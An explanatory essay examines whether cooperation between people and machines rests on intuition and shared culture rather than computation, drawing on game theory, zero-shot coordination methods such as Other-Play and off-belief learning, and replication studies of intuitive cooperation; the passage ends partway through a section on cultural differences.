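# Does cooperation between people and machines depend on intuition and shared culture rather than computational power?

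## What does the claim say, and where does it come from?

Human–machine cooperation is the study of how computer programs can work with people to the benefit of both. It draws on computer science, economics, psychology and game theory, the mathematics of situations in which one party's best choice depends on what others choose. Much of the best-known work in artificial intelligence had a different aim, and researchers often measured progress by whether a machine could beat a person at chess, checkers, poker or Go. These games are zero-sum, meaning that one side's gain is the other's loss. A program can win them without its opponent's goodwill, even if the opponent can't make sense of its moves.

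In *Cooperating with machines* (2018), Crandall, Oudah and colleagues studied interactions in which the interests of a person and a machine only partly overlap. To explain why these need a different approach, they wrote that cooperation "does not require sheer computational power". They said that intuition, cultural norms, emotions, signals and "pre-evolved dispositions" help people cooperate. This was a premise that they supported by citing earlier work on people, but did not test. Their experiments tested a learning algorithm that could exchange simple messages with its partner.

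The wording changed before publication. *Cooperating with Machines* (Crandall, Oudah and colleagues, 2017), the preprint of the article, said that human cooperation "relies on" these things, and contrasted it with AI, which depends on "computationally intensive search and random exploration" to find its strategies. The final abstract uses the weaker verb "facilitated", which leaves room for other routes to cooperation. It also refers to cooperation in general instead of human cooperation, which extends the claim to machines.

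### The research behind the claim

The case for intuition rests on *Social heuristics shape intuitive cooperation* (2014), by the psychologist David Rand and colleagues. They propose that helping others usually benefits the helper in daily life, because people meet again and reputations spread, so people develop a habit of cooperating. Unless they stop to think, they carry this habit into one-off encounters with strangers, where it does not benefit them. In *The evolution of morality and the role of commitment*, Akdeniz and van Veelen (2021) point to a problem with the related idea that people do not bother to tell one-off encounters from lasting ones. In experiments, people judge rather accurately which games are likely to continue.

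The main reference on cultural norms is Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson's *Culture and the evolution of human cooperation* (2009). In earlier work, Richerson and his co-authors (2003) had compared culture to genetic inheritance. People pass culture on and vary in what they learn, so groups can come to differ in their customs, and selection can act on the differences. This work led to the theory of cultural group selection. According to the theory, social learning, together with reward and punishment, can sustain any behaviour within a group, cooperative or not, and groups that have settled on cooperative behaviour then do better than their rivals. In *Cultural group selection and human cooperation*, Smith (2020) accepts that cultural groups compete but finds it unclear whether the process depends on conformism or on a readiness to punish anyone who breaks a norm. Smith interprets the evidence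 as showing that people judge and reshape their group's norms according to their own interests. If so, some apparent norm-following is partly a product of calculation.

The argument about emotions comes from the economist Robert Frank, whose book *Passions Within Reason* (1988) treats them as commitment devices. Collins (2012), in *Robert Frank's Passions Within Reason*, gives the two standard cases. Guilt keeps people from cheating when cheating would benefit them, and anger makes people punish a cheat even when doing so leaves them worse off. Akdeniz and van Veelen explain that although acting unselfishly lowers a person's payoff, being committed to acting unselfishly can raise it, because other people then behave differently.

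Suppose one player can give money to a second, the amount grows in the transfer, and the second can return a share or keep everything. A first player who expects a purely selfish partner gives nothing. If the first player can tell that the second would feel too guilty to keep it all, the first gives the money and both can end up better off. A known emotional tendency can also help one person at another's expense. Someone who angrily rejects a small share of a fixed sum leaves both people with less, and being known for such anger only gets that person a larger share of the same sum.

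Crandall and his co-authors cited the philosopher Brian Skyrms's *The Stag Hunt and the Evolution of Social Structure* (2003) on signals. In a stag hunt, two hunters can bring down a stag only together, while each can catch a hare alone. Hunting the stag makes sense only if a hunter is fairly confident that the other will do the same. Skyrms showed that exchanging signals beforehand can help stag hunting spread through a population, even when sending them has no direct effect on the hunters' payoffs. Game theorists call such signals cheap talk when they also bind nobody. Crandall and colleagues gave cheap talk particular weight because it helps people settle quickly on a good joint plan.

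The evidence for dispositions comes from *Humans display a cooperative phenotype that is domain general and temporally stable* (2014), by Alexander Peysakhovich, Martin Nowak and Rand, which found that people who cooperate in one experimental game tend to cooperate in others and at later dates. *Extending the Cooperative Phenotype* (2017), by Reigstad, Strømland and Tinghög, found the same pattern across games among more than 7,000 people in Norway, Sweden, Austria and the United States. Those who cooperated more also tended to express more trust in strangers. The inclination to cooperate therefore seems to be a lasting trait, at least in these countries. These studies don't show that it is "pre-evolved", because upbringing could also produce a lasting trait.

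### What the sentence could mean

The sentence can be read as a psychological claim that people cooperate out of habit, custom and feeling, without much calculation. Observations of people can confirm or refute that claim.

The claim could also mean that a program must have something like intuition and culture before it can cooperate with anyone. This does not follow from the psychology, since chess programs beat grandmasters without choosing moves the way grandmasters do. Chess is an imperfect comparison, though, because a cooperative move often fails if the partner misreads it, while a winning chess move doesn't depend on the opponent's understanding. Resembling people might therefore matter more in cooperation than in chess, but this would need evidence.

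The sentence could also be about resources, meaning that extra search, training or reasoning contributes little to cooperation. Taken literally, it means only that cooperation does not require these resources, though they may still help.

Crandall and colleagues concluded from their experiments that machines can cooperate with people using a "non-trivial, but ultimately simple" set of mechanisms. Their preprint adds that the algorithm worked without complex models of its partner and without higher-order theory of mind, which is reasoning about what the partner thinks one is thinking. This is some evidence that cooperation can require little computation in repeated two-player games. It also counts against the idea that a machine must acquire human intuition and culture for itself, because the algorithm had learned neither from people. However, its designers had supplied a little human culture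 by giving it a fixed list of messages, such as threats and praise, in terms that people already understood.

### Two games and two problems

Richerson and his co-authors note that "cooperation" has a broad meaning, which covers every form of mutually beneficial joint action, and a narrow one. Two small games show the difference. In the first, two drivers approach each other on a narrow road, and each must keep to one side. The first number in each cell is driver A's payoff and the second is driver B's.

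| | B keeps left | B keeps right |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps left** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **A keeps right** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

An equilibrium is a set of choices from which no player can gain by changing only their own choice. It is an equilibrium for both drivers to keep left, and another for both to keep right. A third is for each driver to toss a coin, but they then pass safely only half the time. The drivers are in a coordination game, which means that players gain by matching or fitting their choices and that more than one way of doing so is stable.

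The drivers have no conflict of interest, but driver A doesn't know what B will do. If A thinks that B will keep left with probability *p*, keeping left is worth *p* to A and keeping right is worth 1 − *p*, so A should keep left when *p* is above one half and right when it is below. Nothing in the table determines *p*. On real roads it is determined by a convention, a regularity that people follow because they expect others to follow it, though a different one would have worked as well. For example, drivers keep left in Britain and right in France.

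Where no convention exists, people may still coordinate without communicating if there is a focal point, an option that stands out to all of them. The economist Thomas Schelling introduced the idea in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). For example, two friends who lose each other in a strange town might both go to the main railway station, even though they never agreed to and may never have faced the problem before.

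The second game is the prisoner's dilemma. Akdeniz and van Veelen define it by two conditions: each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, and yet mutual cooperation is better for both than mutual defection. These payoffs satisfy both conditions:

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B cooperates, A gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If B defects, A gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Suppose again that A thinks B will cooperate with probability *q*. Cooperating is then worth 3*q* to A, and defecting is worth 5*q* + (1 − *q*), or 4*q* + 1. The advantage of defecting is *q* + 1, which is positive whatever *q* is. Better prediction therefore does not help cooperation here, since A would gain by defecting even if A knew B's choice with certainty. This is a social dilemma, a game in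 which each player gains by not cooperating, though everyone does better if all cooperate than if none do. The public goods game extends it to larger groups, in which each member can hold back a contribution and still benefit from the others' contributions.

A player may therefore fail to cooperate because they don't know what their partner will do, or because they are unwilling to cooperate even when they do know. The list from Crandall and his co-authors includes remedies for both problems. A shared norm about which side to drive on removes the drivers' uncertainty. So does cheap talk, since a driver who announces "left" gains nothing by lying. In a single prisoner's dilemma, the same kind of message is much less useful, because a player who promises to cooperate wants the other to cooperate whether or not the promise is sincere. Guilt and a cooperative disposition make players more willing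 to cooperate.

The two problems are also connected. If guilt takes 3 points from anyone who defects on a cooperating partner, the temptation payoff falls from 5 to 2, and mutual cooperation becomes an equilibrium. Mutual defection is still an equilibrium, since a player who cooperates alone gets 0 instead of 1. Each player is now willing to cooperate if the other does, but has to work out whether the other will.

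Repetition has a similar effect. If both players cooperate until the other defects, and then defect for good, neither gains by defecting first as long as the chance of another round is always at least one half. But two players who always defect are also in equilibrium. Crandall and his co-authors studied repeated games, so their algorithm faced both difficulties.

*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020), a survey that set out a research programme, makes a similar distinction. It says much of the research is likely to deal with pure common interest, as in the driving game, and calls for more work on mixed motives, where trust, deception and commitment become problems. It defines the field broadly enough to include both, as research that tries to help people and machines find ways to improve their joint welfare.

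In May 2021, Allan Dafoe and five co-authors published a shorter version of that programme in *Nature*, titled "Cooperative AI: machines must learn to find common ground". According to the University of Waterloo's *Kate Larson and her colleagues publish commentary in Nature* (2021), they argued that AI assistants and recommendation systems deal with billions of people but understand little about them, and that progress elsewhere in AI will probably not produce cooperative intelligence as a side effect. They therefore wanted research on cooperative games, on norms, and on the social tools and infrastructure that support cooperation. In the Alignment Newsletter, Rohin Shah of DeepMind described the proposal as a shift from autonomous systems, which researchers typically build in settings without other agents, to systems that promote mutually beneficial joint action. Like Crandall and his co-authors,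 Dafoe's group thought that skill at other tasks would not by itself produce cooperation. But their proposal is about where research effort should go, and a machine that understands norms might still need a great deal of computing power to learn them.

### An objection to the contrast

That possibility leads to the main objection to the 2018 claim, which is that intuition and shared culture may not be alternatives to computation. Intuition may be the stored result of earlier computation. AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, had a neural network that could propose a plausible move before any search, but only after long training on human games and on games against versions of itself. A person's quick sense of what is fair may likewise come from years of experience. Culture may be data that a machine can learn. If both are true, cooperation that depends on intuition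 and culture also depends on the computation needed to acquire them.

The contrast can still hold if its terms are defined more narrowly. Intuition here means responding quickly at the moment of choice, from habit or a learned pattern and without step-by-step deliberation, however much work went into acquiring the response. Shared culture means the norms, conventions and associations that members of a population have learned from one another and expect one another to know. Computational power means the amount of search, training or step-by-step reasoning that goes into a decision, as distinct from the information the decision uses.

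By these definitions, an agent can both be intuitive and use a lot of computation, as AlphaGo's network did. Computation and information, however, can vary separately, so experiments can compare them. A researcher can give an agent more training without more knowledge of people, or the reverse, and see which improves its cooperation with a human partner.

Self-play, in which an agent trains by playing with copies of itself, is the clearest case of computation without information about people. Two copies of a driving program could practise on the narrow road a billion times, settle on keeping left and never collide again. They would still have no information about which side French drivers use, though they could get it from a single look at a French road with almost no computation.

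## Can computation alone find the convention a partner follows?

On the narrow road, keeping left and keeping right are equally good equilibria, so a player who has worked out every consequence of the rules still has no reason to expect left rather than right. Game theorists call this the problem of equilibrium selection. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it with a game in which two people each pick a number from 1 to 100 and win a prize if the numbers match. Of the 10,000 possible pairs of choices, 100 win. All 100 are equilibria with the same payoff, and equilibrium theory does not predict which one will occur.

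Suppose that an agent, after all its calculations, must still regard its partner as equally likely to choose any of *n* options. Every option the agent could choose then has a 1/*n* chance of matching the partner's choice, so the agent does no better than if it had chosen at random. To do better, it needs some reason to think the partner more likely to choose some options than others. Calculation can sometimes supply that reason, but only under certain assumptions about the partner.

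### Expectations need a starting point

Schelling (1960), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, explains why a focal point is hard to deduce. A man who loses his wife in a department store can't simply predict where she will go, because she will go where she predicts he will go, which depends on where she thinks he expects her to go, and so on. Schelling thought that finding the obvious meeting place depends on imagination more than on logic. The clue might be an analogy, a precedent, a symmetry, or something the two know about each other.

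Later in the book, Schelling makes a stronger claim, that nobody can derive the principles of successful play in such games by purely analytical means. In a zero-sum game, each player can work out a safe strategy alone. In a coordination game, the players have to convey hints to each other, and only a trial with real people can show whether they understand them. Schelling compares deriving the principles analytically to proving by deduction that a joke is bound to be funny. His argument rules out deducing the clue from the rules of the game, but it leaves open whether a machine could learn from experience which clues people notice.

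In *Convention* (1969), the philosopher David Lewis analyzed the regress that arises when two people try to meet. I will go to the station if I expect you to go there, and I will expect that if I think you expect me to go there. Lewis calls these first-order and second-order expectations, and higher orders follow in the same way. Someone who has an expectation of any order, and who trusts the other person's preferences and good sense, can reason from it step by step to a decision. But the reasoning has to start from such an expectation, and adding more steps doesn't create one.

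Lewis says that a first expectation can come from an agreement, a salient option or a precedent. Even a precedent needs interpreting. Suppose I telephoned you yesterday, the line failed, and I rang back. Today you telephone me and the line fails again. Doing the same as last time could mean that I ring back, or that the original caller, now you, does. Lewis points out that any precedent fits innumerable analogies, and that people can follow a precedent only because they mostly notice the same few analogies. Lepore and Stone, in *David Lewis on Convention*, therefore read him as saying that coordination takes a distinctive social competence, which for convention rests on people's knowledge and experience of one another.

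### The lever game

In some games, though, the payoffs make one option stand out. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) describes a simple game in which two strangers each choose one of ten levers without communicating. If they choose the same lever, both receive its payoff, and otherwise they get nothing. Nine levers have a payoff of 1, and the tenth has a payoff of 0.9.

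An agent trained by self-play settles on one of the nine better levers and earns 1 with its training partner. Which lever it settles on depends on chance during training. When two agents from separate runs are paired, a test called cross-play, they choose the same lever about one time in nine and earn 0.11 on average. Longer training doesn't help, because each agent already plays perfectly with its own partner.

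Other-Play changes what the agent trains for. Write π₁ and π₂ for the two players' policies, meaning their rules for choosing actions, and *J* for the average payoff when they play together. Self-play looks for the pair that makes *J*(π₁, π₂) as large as possible. Other-Play maximises

E[ *J*(π₁, φ(π₂)) ],

where φ is a symmetry of the game, a renaming that leaves all the payoffs as they were, and E is the average over all such renamings. Swapping the names of two levers that pay 1 is a symmetry. Swapping one of them with the 0.9 lever is not. In practice, each agent sees the game under its own random renaming in every round of training, so it cannot build up a private understanding with its partner about "lever four".

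Suppose both agents choose the odd lever with probability *p* and one of the other nine otherwise. Under random renaming, their average payoff is 0.9*p*² + (1 − *p*)²/9. This is 0.11 when *p* is 0, 0.9 when *p* is 1, and lower than 0.9 in between, so Other-Play always chooses the odd lever. It would do so even if that lever paid only 0.12. Lewis had already observed that an option can be salient by being uniquely bad.

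Here an agent can work out which lever to choose without any record of its partner's behaviour, which counts against the view that only shared experience can coordinate strangers. But it has to assume that its partner also reasons about symmetry. With a partner trained by self-play, the odd lever earns nothing. Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*, note that an agent trained to do well with a population of self-play agents would spread its choices over the nine levers that pay 1. Hu and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that designers build their agents separately but agree beforehand on a learning method. They also give the agents the list of symmetries and assume that both know the same game, an assumption that *Noisy Zero-Shot Coordination* (2024) drops.

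If all ten levers have a payoff of 1, they are interchangeable, so Other-Play can only choose at random, and two agents match one time in ten. Painting one lever red leaves the payoffs unchanged, but two people may well both choose it. Hu and his co-authors deliberately exclude such labels because the labels' value comes from context that the players already share.

| How both players choose | Nine levers pay 1, one pays 0.9 | All ten levers pay 1 |
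|---|---|---|
| Self-play in separate runs | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| Other-Play | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| The same salient lever that pays 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The last row depends on both players finding the same lever salient. If the levers carry numbers instead of paint, one player may think of 1 and the other of 7. Aharon and colleagues express this with a salience function, which scores how strongly each equilibrium stands out to a player. A focal point is an equilibrium with the highest score. Two players can rely on choosing the same one only if their functions give the same equilibrium the highest score and they break any ties in the same way. These scores can't be calculated from the payoffs, which are equal for all ten levers. They depend on the players, and people's scores are evidently similar enough for them to match far more often than chance.

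Reasoning about symmetry can also fail to identify a single convention in less obvious cases. Treutlein and his co-authors consider a game with two levers and two rounds. Players earn 1 in each round if they match and lose 1 if they don't, and they see each other's first choice before making the second. In the first round they can only guess. If they match, they can match again by both repeating their choice or both switching, since there is only one other lever. Players who share either rule earn an average of 0.5 over the two rounds, and Other-Play rates the rules equally. But if one player follows the repeat rule and the other follows the switch rule, they lose an average of 0.5.

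A rule for breaking ties fixes this. Treutlein and colleagues proved that Other-Play with such a rule is the best possible method when players can agree on an algorithm but not on labels. They implemented the rule by giving every agent the same randomly generated scoring function and having each agent pick the policy with the highest score. They found this unsatisfactory because zero-shot coordination, which means working well with a new partner from the first encounter, is supposed to do without arbitrary prior agreements. They suggest that a natural bias towards simplicity, if all players had it, could justify repeating the first choice. Such a bias would be a modest example of the shared dispositions that Crandall and his co-authors list.

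### Working out what a partner's action means

The lever game ends after one choice. In longer games, an agent also has to decide what its partner's earlier actions reveal. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021) illustrate this problem in *Off-Belief Learning* with a game for two players, Alice and Bob. Alice sees whether a hidden pet is a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess which. A correct guess earns the pair 10 points, and a wrong one loses them 10. Alice can switch on a light without losing points, give up 5 points to remove a barrier so that Bob sees the pet, or end the game for 1 point. Bob can decline to guess and take 0.5 points.

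Agents trained by self-play use a light as a code for dog or cat. "On" means dog in some training runs and cat in others, so when agents from different runs play together, they score 10 about half the time and −10 the other half. Off-belief learning prevents this by separating what an agent assumes about the past from what it assumes about the future.

The method starts from a policy that acts at random, called π₀. A level-1 agent estimates the hidden facts as if π₀ had chosen every action so far. A random player would switch on the light equally often for a cat and for a dog, so the light tells a level-1 Bob nothing. Removing the barrier does tell him something, because he then sees the pet for himself. When choosing its own action, however, the agent assumes that everyone will play the level-1 policy from then on. Alice can therefore count on Bob to make sensible use of what he sees. She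 removes the barrier, Bob guesses correctly, and they earn 10 − 5 = 5. In symbols, the value of a position after a history *h* is

*V*(*h*) = E[ *V*^π₁(*s*) ], with *s* drawn from the situations that π₀ would make likely given *h*,

where *V*^π₁(*s*) is what the players will earn from situation *s* onwards if all of them follow the level-1 policy, π₁.

To build level 2, the designer repeats the training with the level-1 policy in place of π₀. A level-2 agent interprets past actions as those of a sensible level-1 player and expects level-2 play in the future. If its partner passes up a move that looks good, the agent infers that the partner probably knows a reason not to make it. A level-3 agent interprets past actions as level-2 play, and so on. Actions thus gain meanings beyond their literal effects, but every agent derives these meanings in the same order from the same starting point.

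Hu and colleagues proved that the starting policy determines a unique result once the designer sets how strongly the agent favours better actions over worse ones, so separately trained agents should understand one another. In practice, their policies diverged at the higher levels, even in the pet game, because some situations were rare in training and small errors grew from level to level.

The theorem applies to games in which players take turns. When both players move once and at the same time, there are no past actions to reinterpret, and off-belief learning is the same as self-play. The paper's remedy is to put the moves in order but hide the first from the second player. In the lever game, this gives a unique but poor policy. The second player assumes that the first chose at random, which makes each lever with a reward of 1 worth 0.1 and the odd lever worth 0.09. The second player therefore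 chooses at random among the nine better levers, and the first player does best to do the same. Although they reason identically, they match only one time in nine.

Agreement among such agents also does not guarantee agreement with people. In *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions*, Fukushima and Puphal (2026) found that no level of the hierarchy learned to use a kind of indirect hint that experienced human players use in the card game Hanabi.

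### Can better reasoning select an equilibrium?

Some theorists reply that standard game theory leaves out the reasoning people use to select an equilibrium. In a simple example, two players each choose High or Low. Each gets 2 if both choose High, 1 if both choose Low, and nothing otherwise. Both choosing Low is an equilibrium, because Low is the best choice for a player who expects the other to choose it, but almost everyone would choose High without hesitation.

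The economists Michael Bacharach and Robert Sugden explain this by team reasoning. Each player asks what the two of them should do together, rather than what to do given the other's likely choice, then finds the best combination and does their own part in it. Other-Play is similar in that it looks for the best joint policy for players who can't tell identical levers apart. A team reasoner has to assume that the partner also thinks of the two as a team and sees the same options. If the partner doesn't, doing one's own part may achieve nothing.

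Level-k models don't require players to reason as a team. A level-0 player chooses by some simple rule, often at random. A level-1 player chooses the best reply to level 0, a level-2 player the best reply to level 1, and so on. Against a random partner, High has an expected payoff of 1 and Low 0.5, so a level-1 player chooses High, and so do players at every higher level. Such a player has to assume both how level 0 behaves and how many steps the partner takes. Experiments typically find that people take one to three steps, according to Fukushima and Puphal, so a machine that took twenty could be assuming more steps than its partner takes.

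Level-k reasoning goes wrong at the first step in the lever game, because the best reply to a random partner is any of the nine levers with a reward of 1. In their work on Other-Play, Hu and colleagues tried level-k methods in Hanabi and found that the resulting agents coordinated badly with separately trained ones. They concluded, in hindsight, that these methods were bound to fail in the lever game too. If a modeller instead assumed that level 0 picks whatever is salient, such as the red lever, all higher levels would pick it too, but only because the modeller had supplied the answer at level 0.

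The psychologists Jennifer Misyak and Nick Chater proposed virtual bargaining in 2014. Players imagine what they would agree on if they could talk, then act as if they had agreed on it. Schelling had suggested something close to this for the couple in the store, who might each ask where they would have arranged to meet. The approach is useful when interests differ, because players can consider what each side would accept. Each player has to assume that the other is also imagining a bargain and that both would arrive at the same one. With ten equal levers, they would readily agree to pull the same lever, but they would still need a reason to choose a particular one.

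These replies show that reasoning can do more than standard equilibrium theory allows. They work when the structure of the game singles out one solution and the partner reasons in a compatible way. Relying on the second condition requires information about the partner, but a single fact about how someone reasons can settle many different games. Reasoning alone still cannot determine which side of the road people drive on in France, because the structure of that game favors neither side.

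### What a few observations can add

For cases like the French road, the obvious remedy is to watch some drivers. Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018), in *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play*, developed a method that combines self-play with a small sample of a group's behaviour. During training, each agent tries to maximise

reward from the game + λ × Σ log π(*a* | *s*),

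where the sum runs over the observed cases in which a member of the group took action *a* in situation *s*, and π(*a* | *s*) is the probability that the agent would have done the same. The number λ sets how much this agreement counts. The agent thus learns to play well, but is drawn towards ways of playing well that fit the observations.

The method assumes that the group already follows some equilibrium, so observations are needed only to distinguish one workable convention from another. Without this assumption, a few observations would not determine the group's behaviour in any other situation.

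In one experiment, ten agents moved around a grid, gaining 1 point for reaching a goal and losing 5 for hitting one another. Over 20 separate training runs, some groups learned to drive on the left and others on the right, and an agent did badly when moved to a group with the other convention. Lerer and Peysakhovich then trained newcomers with observations of the group they would join. Twenty observations, two for each agent, were enough to guide a newcomer to the group's convention, but far too few to teach it to drive by imitation alone. Nearly all the effort went into computation, since training took 800,000 rounds of play, but without the observations, the side that agents learned to drive on was a matter of chance.

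In a second experiment, a speaker had 20 symbols for telling a listener which of three landmarks to approach. If each landmark has its own symbol, there are 20 × 19 × 18 = 6,840 possible codes, so identifying the right one takes about 13 yes-or-no answers. A speaker could learn the code by imitation because it only has to map landmarks to symbols. Imitation alone failed for the listener, which also has to find its way to the landmark, but self-play with a relatively small number of observations succeeded.

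The third experiment used a version of the stag hunt, in which agents trained by ordinary self-play never learned to hunt together. Hunting the stag is rarely rewarded while the partner is still learning, so both agents settle for gathering plants. With a moderate amount of data from agents that did hunt, new agents often learned to hunt too, and earned more than two agents trained by ordinary self-play. Observing others can therefore lead an agent to a better equilibrium than it would reach through self-play alone.

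The partners in all three experiments were artificial agents whose behaviour was already settled. People vary more, and they may change how they act when a newcomer arrives. Lerer and Peysakhovich also chose games in which nobody gains by breaking the convention, so their results apply only to the problem of predicting what a partner will do.

### The cost of computing a good joint plan

Coordination can also be hard when nobody is in doubt about their partner. Suppose a single designer writes the plans for two robots that see different things and can't share what they see. The robots will follow whatever convention the designer gives them, but the designer still has to find a good pair of plans. Each plan must specify an action for every possible series of observations. With two possible observations and two actions at each step, a five-step plan must cover 31 histories, so there are 2³¹,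 or about two billion, possible plans for each robot and about 4.6 × 10¹⁸ possible pairs.

Daniel Bernstein and colleagues (2002) proved in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* that finding the best joint plan over a limited number of steps is NEXP-complete, even for two agents. This means it is among the hardest problems for which a computer could check a proposed solution in exponential time. No algorithm can solve every case in a time that grows only as a power of the problem's size, although such algorithms do exist for a single agent that sees the whole situation.

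This limit is separate from the one in the lever game. Ten equal levers are easy to analyse, and a faster computer would not help two strangers choose the same one. The designer of the two robots doesn't have to coordinate strangers and could benefit from all the computing power available.

Most real tasks involve both limits, because an agent also needs computation to use the information it has. Treutlein and colleagues note that finding the symmetries of a game, which Other-Play takes as given, is as hard as deciding whether two arbitrary networks are the same apart from the names of their nodes. The economists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten devised a general theory for selecting one equilibrium in any game, but computing its answer is infeasible in large games. An agent with a few observations of a group could in principle list every equilibrium and keep the one that best fits them,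 but the list soon becomes too long to compute, so Lerer and Peysakhovich turned to self-play.

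## Do people cooperate by intuition and shared culture?

Crandall and his co-authors relied on earlier research in psychology and economics when they listed intuition and cultural norms among the things that help people cooperate. Researchers have tested the role of intuition mainly with social dilemmas, where the difficulty is being willing to cooperate, and the role of culture mainly with coordination games, where the difficulty is knowing what the other person will do.

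### A habit carried over from daily life

Rand and his colleagues propose that cooperation is a habit people bring from daily life. They call this the social heuristics hypothesis (a heuristic is a rule of thumb). It predicts that in a one-off game with strangers, people will cooperate more when they decide by intuition than when they deliberate.

Rand, Joshua Greene and Martin Nowak tested this prediction in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed* (2012), using a public goods game for four strangers. In the online version, each player received 40 cents and decided how much to put into a common pot. The experimenters doubled the pot and divided it equally among the four. A player who put in a cent got back only half a cent from it, although the group gained. If all four gave everything, each ended with 80 cents, but a player who kept everything while the other three gave everything ended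 with a dollar.

Players who decided faster gave more, but that might only mean that generous people decide quickly. So the researchers also told some players to decide within 10 seconds and others to wait at least 10 seconds, and the hurried players gave more. In a laboratory version, among players who kept to the time limits, the hurried players gave about 15 percentage points more of their starting money.

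For their 2014 paper, Rand and his colleagues pooled all the time-pressure experiments on cooperation they had run over two years (15 studies and 6,910 decisions) and added a new experiment. On average, time pressure increased cooperation. The effect varied a good deal, partly with people's experience of such experiments. This fits the hypothesis, since people who have played many one-off games may have learned a different habit.

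Adam Bear and Rand (2016) asked in *Intuition, Deliberation, and the Evolution of Cooperation* whether natural selection would produce such habits. In their model, an agent that cooperates gives up *c* and provides its partner with a larger benefit *b*. With probability *p*, the encounter is a lasting one in which partners can reciprocate. Two cooperators then earn *b* − *c* each, but if either agent defects, both earn nothing. Otherwise, the encounter is a one-off, and defecting saves *c* whatever the partner does. An agent acting on intuition can't tell the two kinds of encounter apart. It can deliberate to find out which kind it is in and choose accordingly, but deliberating reduces its payoff by an amount that varies from one encounter to the next.

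Consider an agent among others that cooperate in lasting encounters. If its intuition is to cooperate, it goes wrong only in one-offs, and loses (1 − *p*)*c* on average by not deliberating. If its intuition is to defect, it goes wrong only in lasting encounters, and loses *p*(*b* − *c*). The cooperative intuition is the cheaper mistake when

(1 − *p*)*c* < *p*(*b* − *c*), which simplifies to *p* > *c*/*b*.

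In Bear and Rand's model, if cooperating gives the partner four times what the cooperator gives up, a cooperative intuition is worth having once more than a quarter of encounters are lasting. An agent with this intuition deliberates when that takes little effort, and then defects if the encounter is a one-off. When lasting encounters are rare, selection favours agents that defect by intuition and never deliberate. Selection never favours agents that become more cooperative by deliberating.

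That last result depends on Bear and Rand's assumption that all costs of deliberation up to some maximum are equally likely. Stephan Jagau and Matthijs van Veelen showed in 2017 that with other distributions of costs, selection can also favour agents that defect by habit and cooperate after thinking. Evolutionary theory is therefore compatible with either pattern, and only experiments can show which one people follow.

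### What other laboratories found

In 2017, 21 laboratories repeated Rand, Greene and Nowak's laboratory experiment on time pressure. They registered their methods and analyses in advance, and Rand vetted the protocol. Among all participants, hurried players gave 0.37 percentage points less than players who had to wait, which is practically no difference. By the same calculation, hurried players in the original experiment gave 8.6 points more.

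Researchers then disagreed about the players who missed the time limit. About 66% of the players who had to decide within 10 seconds took longer, while 7.5% of those who had to wait answered too soon. When the laboratories left out everyone who had broken the rule, as the original study did, the hurried players gave 10.4 points more than those who had waited.

Leaving out people who break the time rules can create an effect where none exists. Suppose that half of all people decide quickly and give everything, the other half decide slowly and give nothing, and time limits don't change what anyone gives. Under time pressure, only the quick half answer in time, so the average gift among those who comply is 100%. In the group told to wait, everyone can comply, so the average is 50%. An analysis of only those who complied would make time pressure appear to raise giving by 50 percentage points.

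Including people who took their time also causes a problem, because they did not experience the treatment and their answers dilute any real effect. Rand argued that leaving them out is justified if those who comply resemble those who don't, and he saw no sign that the two groups differed in the characteristics researchers had measured. Other economists later re-examined his 2014 data and found that the groups did differ. Even with this dilution, if hurrying raised giving by 10 points among the third of players who complied, the comparison of all players should have shown a difference of roughly 3 points, but it showed none.

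A better approach is to get people to keep to the time limit. Gustav Tinghög and colleagues did this in 2013 by mentioning the limit in the instructions, and found that time pressure had no effect on cooperation. But Isler, Maule and Starmer (2018), in *Is intuition really cooperative?*, secured compliance with a different procedure, checked that players understood the game, and found that time pressure increased cooperation. In a 2021 follow-up, the three researchers and the economist Simon Gächter compared two versions of the dilemma. Deliberation tended to make free-riding more likely when players started with private money they could contribute, as the hypothesis predicts, but it made players more cooperative when the money started in a common pot they could take from. The researchers described the effects of intuition as small and dependent on context.

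Experimenters have pushed people towards intuition with time pressure, but also by giving them a second task, tiring them beforehand, or asking them to trust their intuition. In 2020, a group of economists published a meta-analysis that pooled the results of 82 experiments using these methods, with 29,315 participants. All the experiments were one-off games in which players chose at the same time. On average, people who had been pushed towards intuition gave 2.2 percentage points more. In an earlier meta-analysis, Rand had found a difference of about 6 points among participants who followed the instructions and about 4 among all participants.

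Even the 2.2 points came almost entirely from six experiments in which researchers asked people to rely on emotion instead of reason. These instructions raised cooperation by about 15 points more than time pressure did. In the other 76 experiments, the average effect was 1 point, which chance could explain, and the results varied much less between experiments. Among studies with analyses registered in advance, the effect was 0.8 points.

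The economists suspected that the six experiments measured something other than intuition, because a person told by an experimenter to "use your heart" may take it as a request to be kind, whereas "decide within ten seconds" gives no such hint. Appeals to emotion may instead be the only instructions that make people rely on intuition, but the social heuristics hypothesis gave no reason to expect this. Rand replied with a larger meta-analysis and objected that the economists had left out games in which players move in turn. The economists answered that including those games made little difference. They also found no clear tendency for experiments with better compliance to show larger effects.

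A true effect of 1 point could still exist, but it would matter little in explaining why people cooperate. The economists calculated that a single experiment would need about 50,000 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect that small.

These null results count against the idea that intuition makes people more cooperative than deliberation does, but they do not show that cooperation needs deliberation. People who had only a few seconds to decide, or who decided while doing another task, gave about as much as people who had time to think. This is consistent with the narrower claim that cooperation does not require much computation at the moment of choice. Whether extra reasoning makes language models more selfish is a separate question, because their habits come from training rather than daily life.

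### Different places, different habits

If people's first impulses come from daily life, people in different societies should have different impulses. *Cooperation, decision time, and culture* compares 1,059 Americans and 337 Indians who played a repeated public goods game online with neighbours in a network. In the first round, before anyone knew how their neighbours would behave, most Americans cooperated, and they decided faster when they cooperated than when they defected. Most Indians defected in that round, and they decided faster when they defected.

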